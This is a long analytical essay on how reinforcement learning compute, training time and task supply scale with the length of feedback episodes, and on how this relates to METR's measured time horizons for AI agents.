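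One of their experiments changed the horizon directly, by raising the maximum length of an answer from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000. The model learned more slowly at first, with a lower *B* and a higher *C*ₘ, but its ceiling rose, and with enough compute it overtook the model with shorter answers. The proportional rule can't account for this result, because it gives how much training it takes to reach a fixed level of skill and assumes that the level is reachable at either horizon. Here the model with shorter answers needed less training to reach lower levels of skill, but no amount of training would have brought it to the highest levels that the other model could reach.

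Other changes also raised the ceiling. In an early version of the method, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised *A* from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model, which activates 17 billion parameters per token, outperformed the 8-billion model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. If compute per token grows with the number of active parameters, the larger model needed only about a thirteenth as many tokens. This doesn't clearly contradict Cotra's formula, in which data needs rise with model size, since larger models also reach a given score with less data in pretraining. But it does mean that a developer can reduce the amount of slow feedback needed by using a larger pretrained model.

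Khatri and colleagues also saved compute by dropping uninformative questions. They left out groups of answers that all got the same reward, and permanently removed questions that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. Both changes raised the performance ceiling. The researchers tested mainly on maths, with some code, and left longer interactive tasks to future work.

### Ord's inefficiency argument

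Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute. OpenAI's charts for o1 show that 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised its AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while using 100 times as much compute per answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. At the first rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o1 and o3 shows a roughly similar rate, with the score rising from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold.

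From this he estimates how much more reinforcement learning it would take to produce a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times as much pretraining. Two earlier studies suggest that 100 times as much training helps about as much as 1,000 times as much compute per answer. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as compute per answer does, six instead of three, the same gain takes a million times as much reinforcement learning.

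Developers could afford such increases only while reinforcement learning was a tiny share of the training cost. When it costs 1% as much as pretraining, using ten times as much raises the total cost by about 9%. When the two cost the same, using ten times as much raises the total 5.5-fold. Ord concluded in November 2025 that the cheap gains would end after reinforcement learning grew by perhaps another factor of 10 or 100.

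The cost arithmetic is sound, but the slope is less certain. In a reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data on reinforcement learning returns thin and notes that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. The slope comes mostly from one company's charts for one competition. GPT-5 fits the slope if OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning as for o3, but Ord infers that figure from the expected pattern. Because the slope is an exponent, a small error in it also changes the estimate a lot. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude as compute per answer, instead of twice as many, the factor of a million would fall to about 30,000.

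In an essay published by Oxford AIGI, he attributes the poor returns to the small amount of information in each reward. This can't be the whole explanation. If every FLOP of reinforcement learning provided a thousandth as much information as a FLOP of pretraining, each gain would take a thousand times as much compute, but ten times as much compute would still bring the usual improvement. The returns get worse with scale only if the information per FLOP keeps falling.

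Answers that get longer during training could have this effect. Suppose answer length rises in proportion to the number of training steps so far, as it roughly might when a model learns to reason for longer. Total compute then grows as the square of the number of episodes, so the number of rewards grows only as the square root of compute. The same increase in feedback would take twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as it would if answers stayed the same length. Ord's estimate is three times as many as in pretraining (six instead of two), so longer answers could account for part of the difference. The same pattern would appear under the proportional rule if the horizon lengthened during a training run.

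Ord's best guess, in the essay from Oxford AIGI, is that reinforcement learning worked so well despite providing so little information because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's game-playing systems became far better than people at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers everything people write about. If he is right, a transformative model would need far more episodes than one skill takes, because it would need a great many skills. If each skill took as much chip time as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, 27 separate skills would take as much as the pretraining did. The same chip time would probably cover more skills than that, because R1-Zero learned maths, code, science and logic in a single run, and when Khatri and colleagues trained a model on maths and code together, they found steady progress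 in both.

### How to divide a compute budget

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments on what share of compute should go to reinforcement learning. The experiments used small models that varied in size and in the amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning. When little compute was available, it was better used for more pretraining. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% of the total for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million, or about 7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. At the same rate, the best share would be about 40% at 37 billion parameters, over ten times R1-Zero's share, though an extrapolation that long is fragile.

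The trend may also reverse. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a developer divides a budget between pretraining, fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning. Pretraining gets the largest share. The best share for reinforcement learning first rises and then falls as the budget grows, and for a given budget it is higher when the labels for intermediate steps contain more errors. If the same holds for real models, slow feedback on final results is worthwhile mainly where nobody can provide accurate feedback on intermediate steps.

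## Agents trained on long tasks: episode length and data cost

An agent works in turns, taking an action such as running a command or opening a web page, reading the result and deciding what to do next. A reasoning model, by contrast, can answer a maths question just by generating text. Developers train both with much the same reinforcement learning, and an agent often receives a single score after hundreds of turns. One attempt can last hours of real time, so longer episodes require resources that Cotra's formula leaves out.

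### Published training runs

The fullest public record is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models. It describes a model with 23.4 billion active parameters trained on nearly a million tasks. In *QwenGyre*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba trained two models to build whole software repositories from written descriptions. For each update, the smaller model made 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks. In the table, a node is a server that holds several GPUs.

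| Model | Tasks | Length of an attempt | Attempts | Reward | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | Software, terminal use, maths, science and others | Median 12 minutes; 2% over an hour | Over 80 million | Tests or known answers, plus a judge that looks for cheating | Up to 10,500 GPUs, four weeks |
| Qwen 3.6 (122 billion parameters) | Building repositories | Hundreds of turns; 1.9 hours on average | About 25,000 in 48 updates | Test-based score, including for unfinished work | 32 nodes, 16 hours for the first 12 updates |
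| Qwen 3.8 (2.4 trillion parameters) | Building repositories | 700,000 tokens | 48 updates | Same | 192 nodes, 75 hours |

The number of attempts used in training Qwen 3.8 is unclear. If there were 512 per update, the reported limit of 384 simultaneous attempts would allow an average of only 1.2 hours per attempt, but 61% of tasks had at least one attempt that lasted four hours or more.

At the rate used for R1-Zero, 700,000 tokens is about 42 subjective hours, or less if the count includes text that the model received more than once, so these episodes are probably well inside Cotra's medium band. The 48 updates raised the model's score on a repository-building benchmark from 52.5% to 58.5%. They took about 116,000 GPU-hours if each node has eight GPUs, as is common. R1-Zero's entire run of 10,400 updates took about 100,000 GPU-hours, though with a much smaller model.

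Beam used far more episodes than R1-Zero. For a model with 23.4 billion active parameters, Cotra's formula with *K* = 1,700 gives about 340 billion data points, about 4,200 times as many as Beam's 80 million attempts. For R1-Zero, the formula gives about 90,000 times as many as the run used. Reflection was teaching a wider range of skills, had more hardware, and saw no sign that the gains were levelling off when the run ended, so Beam's higher count isn't evidence that longer tasks need more episodes.

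OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published nothing comparable for their leading models. Outsiders don't know how many attempts those models made in training, how long the attempts lasted or how much time the hardware spent waiting. Even companies that sell training tasks often can't see whether a customer uses them for reinforcement learning or to generate examples for imitation, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter. The open reports have gaps too. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), on training software agents, notes that reproducing a strong baseline involves choices that neither a named algorithm nor a released model specifies.

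### What a longer attempt costs

Doubling the number of tokens in an attempt at least doubles the computation needed to generate it and to train on it. The computation needed for reading can grow faster, because the program resends the whole history to the model at every turn. If each of 100 turns adds 1,000 tokens, the final transcript is 100,000 tokens long, but the model receives about 5 million tokens in total.

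The model has processed most of that text before and can reuse stored results. In Beam's run, over 94% of the input came from this cache, but for much of the run the remaining input still exceeded the text that the model generated. With 94% of its input cached, the agent in the example would have to process about 300,000 tokens, three times the length of its transcript. This doesn't triple the cost, since models process input much faster than they generate text. Training makes the cache less useful. Whenever the weights changed, Beam's agents had to reprocess their history at the next turn.

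Slow tools hardly affect *H* but still delay training, as DeepSeek found with software tests. Agents that work with images also need more memory. *MintAct* (2026), which trains agents to operate digital environments by sight, splits each small batch of attempts into smaller ones that fit in memory.

Hardware also sits idle while waiting for the slowest attempt. GRPO and similar methods compare attempts at the same task, so one slow attempt delays its whole group. For Qwen 3.6, the average attempt took 1.93 hours, but the slowest in each group of 16 took 2.96 hours on average. If every attempt kept its share of the hardware until its group finished, that hardware would be idle about a third of the time. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes the idle time as severe, and *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026) reports the same problem with agents that operate phones.

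Wang and colleagues reduced the waste by moving groups of GPUs between running agents and training as demand changed. Training Qwen 3.8 for 48 updates took 75 hours this way, compared with 91 hours when all the GPUs switched together and 135 hours with a fixed division between the two jobs. The training scores were about the same in all three cases. Hardware time is therefore a poor measure of how much data a long task requires, since a bad schedule alone can nearly double the hours.

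Someone also has to build the tasks and make sure that the scores reflect how well the agent performed. Most people who discussed prices with Barber and Denain put them at $200 to $2,000 per task, and occasionally $20,000 for complex software work. A million tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would cost $200 million to $2 billion. Reflection found vendors' tasks good but expensive, so it bought some and relied heavily on its own automated pipelines.

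Checking tasks takes more agent time as the tasks get longer. Several interviewees wanted an agent to solve a task at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. For an eight-hour task, 64 attempts take 512 hours of agent time before any training starts. Reflection began with several million candidate tasks and discarded most of them. For terminal tasks, a reference solution had to earn full marks five times out of five, and a script that did nothing had to earn zero just as reliably. Another agent then tried to get full marks by cheating, and Reflection removed every task where it succeeded.

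### Serial time

A developer can run thousands of attempts at once, but the attempts for each update should ideally come from the model produced by the previous update. If episodes last eight hours and every update waits for a fresh batch, 1,000 updates take 8,000 hours, or about 333 days. R1-Zero's 10,400 updates would take nine and a half years at that rate. Adding GPUs doesn't help once every attempt in the batch is running in parallel.

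The developer can shorten the training time in three ways. One is to make fewer, larger updates. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which is useful on long tasks anyway, and Qwen 3.8 gained its six percentage points in only 48 updates. With eight-hour episodes, 48 updates take 16 days.

Another option is to run the episodes faster. If the model spends most of the eight hours generating text, faster generation shortens them. Reflection built a small draft model that proposes several tokens at a time for Beam to accept or reject. In tests of the finished model, this made generation 1.9 to 3 times as fast without changing Beam's output probabilities. Faster generation would not reduce the time spent compiling a program or waiting for a customer to reply.

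The third is to overlap the episodes, so that new attempts start before the model has learned from the old ones. In the Qwen 3.6 run, about 9.5% of tasks had an attempt that lasted at least four hours. If these tasks were spread at random, 96% of batches of 32 would include at least one, so waiting for a complete batch would nearly always take at least four hours. With overlap, an update took 1.34 hours on average, which is about a third of four hours and shorter than the average attempt. The same threefold reduction would cut 333 days to about 111.

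### Training on outdated attempts

Overlapping episodes in this way is called asynchronous training. The drawback is that the model learns from attempts by older versions of itself. When Reflection updated Beam, unfinished attempts continued with the new weights, so different versions of the model could write parts of the same attempt. On average, tokens were five updates old by the time the model trained on them. In the Qwen comparisons, the average age was 1 or 1.5 updates, measured from the start of the attempt.

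Old data is more of a problem for long episodes because small differences between versions of the model add up. Reflection measured how far the probabilities of the model that wrote a token differed from those of the model in training. The median was 0.00022 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.4 bits). Over 10,000 tokens, this comes to 2.2 nats, so the model that wrote the text was typically *e*^2.2, or about nine, times as likely to produce it as the current one. Over 100,000 tokens, the factor is about 3.6 billion. Just after a restart, when both copies had the same weights, 40% of the difference remained, so the age of the data explains only part of it.

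In principle, the training program could correct for this by weighting each attempt by the ratio of the two probabilities. With ratios this extreme, a handful of attempts would dominate every update. Developers therefore tend to correct each token separately and limit the corrections. *GLM-5* describes clipping of this kind, and Wang and colleagues cap each token's weight at 5 and also apply a limit to whole attempts. This keeps training stable, but the correction is only approximate because correcting each token separately ignores how earlier tokens changed the agent's situation.

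It is hard to say how much training on older data reduces learning. The Qwen experiments compared schedules with equally old data, so they show only that the faster schedule did no extra harm. Efficiency also affects data quality. *Arctic-SWE* points out that the system's speed determines how old the experience is, so two teams that use the same algorithm on the same tasks may still train on different data.

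Developers can reduce the delay by updating agents more often. *Li²SAO* (2026) gives coding agents new weights between steps instead of waiting for the attempt to end. The later steps then come from more recent weights, but the earlier ones are as out of date as before.

### Deadlines, summaries and simulated tools

Most developers also limit how long an attempt can last. *Li²SAO* allows 300 turns and one hour. Reflection set different deadlines for different tasks and discarded attempts that exceeded them. If the slowest attempts are also the most thorough, this could teach a model to favor quick approaches, even where slower ones would have worked better.

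Wang and colleagues instead score whatever the agent has finished when its time runs out, so a half-built repository can earn partial credit. This provides feedback from long attempts that would otherwise count as failures, but only on tasks where unfinished work can be scored. That includes programming, since a half-built program may pass some of its tests, but usually not negotiation. Training also excludes any attempt whose evaluation doesn't finish within an overall time limit. For Qwen 3.8, this happened to the longest attempt on 38% of the tasks with complete records.

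Long attempts can also exceed the amount of text that a model can take in at once. Developers usually replace older parts of the history with a summary, and sometimes hand parts of the job to sub-agents. The agent can then continue for hours, but one attempt becomes a tree of overlapping histories. Training on every branch takes a lot of computing time, so Wang and colleagues used at most five per attempt. This matched the scores from using all of them and took 25% less computing time per update. Using only the main branch took even less time but gave lower scores, so some of the useful experience was in the side branches. A summary can also omit a fact that the agent needs a hundred turns later, and it is hard to tell from a single final score which summary was at fault.

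With simulated tools, an agent can practise on a copy of a shopping website thousands of times without buying anything, and the developer can reset the copy after every attempt. Barber and Denain report that a simple copy costs about $20,000 and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack perhaps $300,000, though hundreds of tasks can share one copy. One researcher they interviewed complained that many of the copies on sale are hastily generated and too buggy to be useful. Copies also leave out the people who use the software. For a task like running a company, the behaviour of customers and competitors is the hard part to simulate.

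### Estimates of how much task time training needs

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, estimated how much work, measured in the time it would take people, models would have to practise on if developers spent as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 maths problems, which would take a person about six years without a break at five minutes each. They put the computation for this training at 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Scaling up to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 1,000, gives about 6,000 years, which they round to 10,000. Spread over a million tasks, 10,000 years is about 88 hours per task.

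The starting figures are doubtful, because the one for R1's computation is close to the high estimate that DeepSeek's own numbers contradict. With R1-Zero's 53 billion tokens and 208,000 questions, the same method starts from about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP and two years of work, and ends at about 75,000 years. The method also assumes that an hour of human work takes the same amount of computation to learn from whether it is spent on five-minute problems or on a month-long project, but a forecaster would want to use the estimate to find out whether this is true.

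The three authors work at Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, so they gain if developers believe they need many more environments. The same applies to a second essay, *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), which argues that developers should pay thousands of dollars per task. At 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, an attempt costs $7.50. With 64 attempts per task and five uses of each task, the computation costs $2,400 per task, and it would be foolish to spend that much on a task that cost $100.

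The logic is reasonable, but the essay attributes a group size of 64 to the R1 run, whereas *DeepSeek-R1* reports groups of 16. With 16 attempts, the total falls to $600. Market prices also suggest a lower figure than Mechanize predicted, since $2,000 was near the top of the usual range in Barber and Denain's interviews. The essay's forecast of attempt length has been more accurate. Erdil and colleagues expected about half a million tokens per task within a year, and Qwen 3.8 averaged 700,000 a little over a year later, although on unusually long tasks.

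### The argument that long-form data is too scarce

Some critics of short timelines think that a shortage of suitable data will slow progress by years or even decades. They argue that a worker on a months-long project has to keep track of old code, failed experiments, error reports and changing goals, which can easily add up to a million tokens. Models can accept inputs of that length but have tended to use them badly. Retrieval and summaries help, but a model needs examples of long projects to learn what to retrieve and what to leave out.

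Finished products are poor training examples. A published paper, for instance, omits most of the decisions and dead ends that led to it. The critics would rather train on complete records of the work, but almost none are public. They doubt that models can generate such records, since models can't yet do long projects. If they are right, developers would have to pay many people to record their work for months, and would still need to determine which projects were any good.

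The training runs of 2026 partly resolve this. Reinforcement learning needs a starting point and a way to score the result. The agent produces its own record of doing the task, so nobody has to supply one. Qwen 3.8 trained this way on attempts that lasted hundreds of turns.

Existing software can supply the starting points. Barnett and colleagues proposed "replication training", in which a model has to reproduce the behaviour of an existing program from a detailed specification. Reflection similarly, but on a smaller scale, had an agent remove a substantial feature from a working repository, and Beam had to rebuild it and pass hidden tests. Software also contains a partial record of how people worked. *GLM-5* describes training text built from about 10 million pairs of reported issues and the changes that addressed them, which came to 160 billion tokens after filtering.

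Skills can also transfer to tasks that a model hasn't practised. Beam trained on no search or browsing tasks for the first 83% of its run, yet its score on BrowseComp, a search benchmark, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between 27% and 83% of the way through. This suggests that developers may not need to collect data in every field, though it shows transfer between subjects and not from short tasks to much longer ones.

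These replies work best for software, where tests can score hours of work in minutes. Barnett and colleagues themselves doubt that replication training would teach high-level management or open-ended planning. Developers also need tasks that the current model sometimes completes, so they can't start with month-long projects. A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked whether training a model to do month-long work requires environments that last a month. Nobody has run the experiment to answer this. The scarcity argument is therefore weak for tasks that take hours and have reliable tests, but it may still hold for months-long projects without such tests.

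### Compute, calendar time or the supply of tasks

If a developer makes every task ten times as long and keeps the number of attempts the same, computation rises about tenfold, or somewhat more if agents keep rereading their histories. The developer needs no more tasks, but each one costs more to build and test. Unless more of the work overlaps, the calendar time for each update also rises tenfold.

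For tasks that last minutes or hours, the clearest effect of length is on computation. Reflection and Alibaba limited most of the waiting by running attempts in parallel and accepting slightly old data. The supply of tasks was also a constraint, mainly because good tests are hard to write, and a task with an unreliable test is no more useful for being short. None of these runs measured whether longer tasks also need more attempts, which would make computation grow faster than the horizon.

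For tasks that last weeks or months, calendar time becomes a tighter limit than money, because more money can buy parallel attempts but can't make a real customer respond sooner. If each attempt takes a month, training can make 12 successive updates a year. Overlapping the attempts threefold, as in the Qwen 3.6 run, allows 36 updates, which is still fewer than the 48 that raised Qwen 3.8's score by six percentage points.

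## Feedback length in training and the length of tasks completed

Training an agent on eight-hour attempts doesn't necessarily produce one that can do a person's eight-hour job. The length of an attempt limits how soon training returns a signal, whereas METR's time horizon measures how long a task a finished model can complete, counted in human working time. Despite the similar names, growth in METR's figures doesn't necessarily mean that effective horizon length (H) has grown, because either quantity can change a great deal while the other stays the same.

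### METR's method

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts.

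METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results. In a note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula that is equivalent to

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h*/4^(1/β).

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original task suite. These values imply a β of about 0.8. With that β, the curve predicts that GPT-5 has an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

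None of these lengths is the time the agent spends working. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. METR also doesn't count many short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, because many people could share the work. A typical long task for METR is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already failed.

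### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The table shows some of METR's 50% horizons. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists rounded values up to Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5's horizon is longer here than above because METR has since enlarged the task suite.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
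| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From the first row to the last, the horizon grew more than 270-fold in about three years, or one doubling every four and a half months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. With the larger suite released in January 2026, METR (2026) got 196 days (about six and a half months) for the full series, but only 89 days for the period since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace at roughly tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. The estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods.

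In March 2026, METR corrected its curve fitting, which had included a penalty term and so had not found the best-fitting curve. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This is small compared with the sampling error, since METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

METR updated its measurements again in November 2026 with evidence on abilities relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked the models to design new evaluations, and its staff found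 none of the designs useful.

### Limits of the task suite

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. By May 2026, the best models were solving so many of the tasks in METR's suite that METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The value for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore only a lower bound and doesn't show whether growth had sped up or slowed down.

The human times are also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the 228 tasks, including most of the longer ones, and used an expert's figure instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by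 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The same proportional increase in the length of tasks an AI can complete may be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult AI systems find each task and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the increase in horizon from GPT-4 to o1 falls within that 2-to-30-minute range. The growth from 30 minutes to 16 hours, which lies above it, is a factor of 32.

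The choice of tasks matters most for the comparison with H. METR uses tasks that a program can score, and developers can use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum critique, points out that AI companies deliberately train on machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks like METR's, and that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time. METR's series therefore shows how task length grew on tasks where feedback was easy to get. METR (2026), a note on the measure's limitations, reports that a METR author found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks involve no other agents and that few of them penalize mistakes.

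### A constant failure rate

The simplest explanation for why models fail at long tasks is that a long task offers more chances to fail. Suppose an agent has the same probability of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then falls like the activity of a radioactive substance:

*p*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

In this model, the 80% horizon is always 0.32 × *h* and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 × *h*. An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than two minutes. The table compares the model with METR's curve for GPT-5, using the values from the original suite.

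| Success rate | Task length with a constant failure rate | Task length on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 20% | 5.3 hours | 12.5 hours |

GPT-5 fails more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than it would if its failure rate per minute of task length were constant. Other models show a similar pattern. METR's original paper found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter. The comparison isn't exact, because METR's curve has just two parameters and can't fit short and long tasks separately.

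The mismatch probably arises because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, six successes in a row would happen on only one task in 64. Many of GPT-5's failures therefore apparently happened because it lacked something the task required, not because of random slips.

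OpenAI's internal records give another reason to doubt a single failure rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to these rates, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon that rose only from 13 minutes to 16. With a constant failure rate, both would have grown by the same factor. This calculation extrapolates to tasks much shorter than two hours, but it agrees with a more detailed analysis, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates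 based on benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

### How the two horizons come apart

The constant-failure model is still useful for showing how task length can grow without slower feedback. Suppose a developer trains a model only on 15-minute tasks, and a long job is a chain of such tasks. At 90% reliability per task, the model has an even chance of completing six or seven in a row, so its 50% horizon is about 1.6 hours. At 99%, it has an even chance of completing 69 in a row, so its 50% horizon is about 17 hours. The feedback horizon is 15 minutes or less in both cases.

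By the same arithmetic, GPT-4's horizon corresponds to an 18% chance of failure per minute of human work, and a 16-hour horizon to 0.07%. In its original paper, METR attributes progress partly to greater reliability and partly to better reasoning and tool use. But real chains are harder than this calculation suggests. In the experiments with chained maths problems, models solved far fewer chains than their accuracy on single problems implied. In Kim and colleagues' study, the transfer to longer tasks was only to longer versions of the same tasks.

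The two measures also differ because of the model's speed. If an agent writes 20,000 tokens to finish a job that takes a person two hours, its attempt lasts about 71 subjective minutes (ignoring any text it has to read). Even if the agent receives no feedback until the end, its wait for feedback is shorter in subjective time than the human task.

H can also be much longer than the task. In the gas leak example, three-minute calls have an H of about three weeks. And a company could train a model on very long attempts with little success. The model would then have a short METR horizon, despite the slow and expensive feedback.

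### The AI Futures account

AI Futures Project nevertheless uses Cotra's concept to explain METR's results. METR observed that people usually do better on a hard task if they spend more time on it, whereas an AI agent's performance levels off. AI Futures Project attributes this plateau to a lack of practice. It guesses that training might consist of 90% next-token prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else, because quick tasks are cheap to run and grade.

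People grow up practising tasks of many lengths, such as friendships and term papers. They also inherit the results of a very long evolutionary history and learn from far fewer examples than neural networks do. A network that needed a billion practice runs at a ten-hour video game would have to play for ten billion hours. On this view, METR's trend shows how fast companies are making up for the missing practice by training on longer tasks, getting models to learn more from each example and scaling up pretraining.

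The account is plausible, but METR's data can't confirm it, because a model would also complete longer tasks if it made fewer mistakes on short steps. GPT-5 fails repeatedly on the same tasks, so it more likely lacks a skill than has bad luck, but that skill could be knowledge of a software library rather than the ability to plan. The guessed percentages also describe an earlier stage of training, before developers began running millions of attempts lasting minutes or hours.

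AI Futures Project also argues that the trend should accelerate, with each further doubling becoming easier as models acquire general skills. People manage a twenty-year project by working on one stage at a time, using general skills such as organisation, planning and learning what they need along the way. The group therefore expects a model to need more new skills to get from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to 100,000-year ones, although both steps multiply the length by roughly 100,000.

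If this is right, a developer might be able to teach these general skills on tasks that last days, and the model could then handle year-long projects without training on year-long feedback. Beyond some task length, the compute needed for training would stop rising in proportion to length, but the argument doesn't establish what that length is. Some projects also require knowledge that only slow experience provides, such as which business plans fail after three years.

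Forecasts are very sensitive to whether the doubling time stays constant. If a 16-hour horizon doubles every four months, it reaches about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work, after 40 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% longer than the last, the horizon reaches about 2,500 hours in the same period. If each takes 10% less time, it becomes infinite after 40 months. METR's note on limitations, by one of the original paper's main authors, warns that changing this single assumption moves the AI Futures forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to settle it.

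People are an awkward standard for an unlimited time horizon. AI Futures Project notes that the people in the original study had a horizon of only about an hour by METR's formal definition, probably because they gave up on artificial tasks they had little reason to finish. It is also uncertain how horizons on benchmark tasks convert to horizons in real work. One of the group's forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a few months in real work, but his range for the equivalent on METR's tasks went up to 1,200 years.

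### What proportional cost would have required

If H had grown 270-fold since GPT-4, as METR's task lengths did, the proportional rule would have required 270 times as much training compute for a model of fixed size, an increase of about 6.5 times a year. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, or 64-fold over three years. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, as Astral Codex Ten's retrospective found for an earlier period, effective compute grew about 1,700-fold. That would have been enough to train a model nearly three times as large at the longer horizon.

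So total compute doesn't rule out proportional growth. But H probably grew far less than that in these training runs. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had an average horizon of 1.004 tokens across pretraining and reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning used as many tokens as pretraining, in attempts of 10,000 tokens each, the average would still be only about two tokens. To raise it to 270, reinforcement learning would have to process about 270 times as many tokens as pretraining, which is far more than in any published run.

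If the leading companies' runs were similar, the length of tasks that models could complete grew far faster than the average horizon of their training. This is evidence against using METR's figures as a stand-in for H, but not against the proportional rule itself, since the models may have learned long tasks from faster feedback.

Pretraining alone probably didn't produce the growth either. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the log-perplexity of the company's models on text they haven't seen, where a lower score means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models score below 0.8. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. According to Lee, GPT-5.2 had a METR horizon of about six hours, half that of Claude Opus 4.6.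 Task length therefore grew about a hundredfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 with little change in next-token prediction.

Zvi concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. This gives some support to the AI Futures account, since reinforcement learning provides slower feedback. But post-training can also include imitating worked examples, which provides feedback on every token. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between the two models, which may affect the scores. Ord suspects that the graph's shape is a measurement artifact.

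The proportional rule could still hold within the reinforcement learning stage. If the number of attempts stayed the same and each attempt became 270 times as long, this stage would need roughly 270 times as much compute. By Ord's cost calculations, developers could increase compute that much only while this stage was a tiny share of the total. *METR Time Horizons* accordingly forecast that growth in task length would slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would make up a sizeable share of spending. A slowdown would be consistent with compute needs that rise with length, but also with ordinary diminishing returns.

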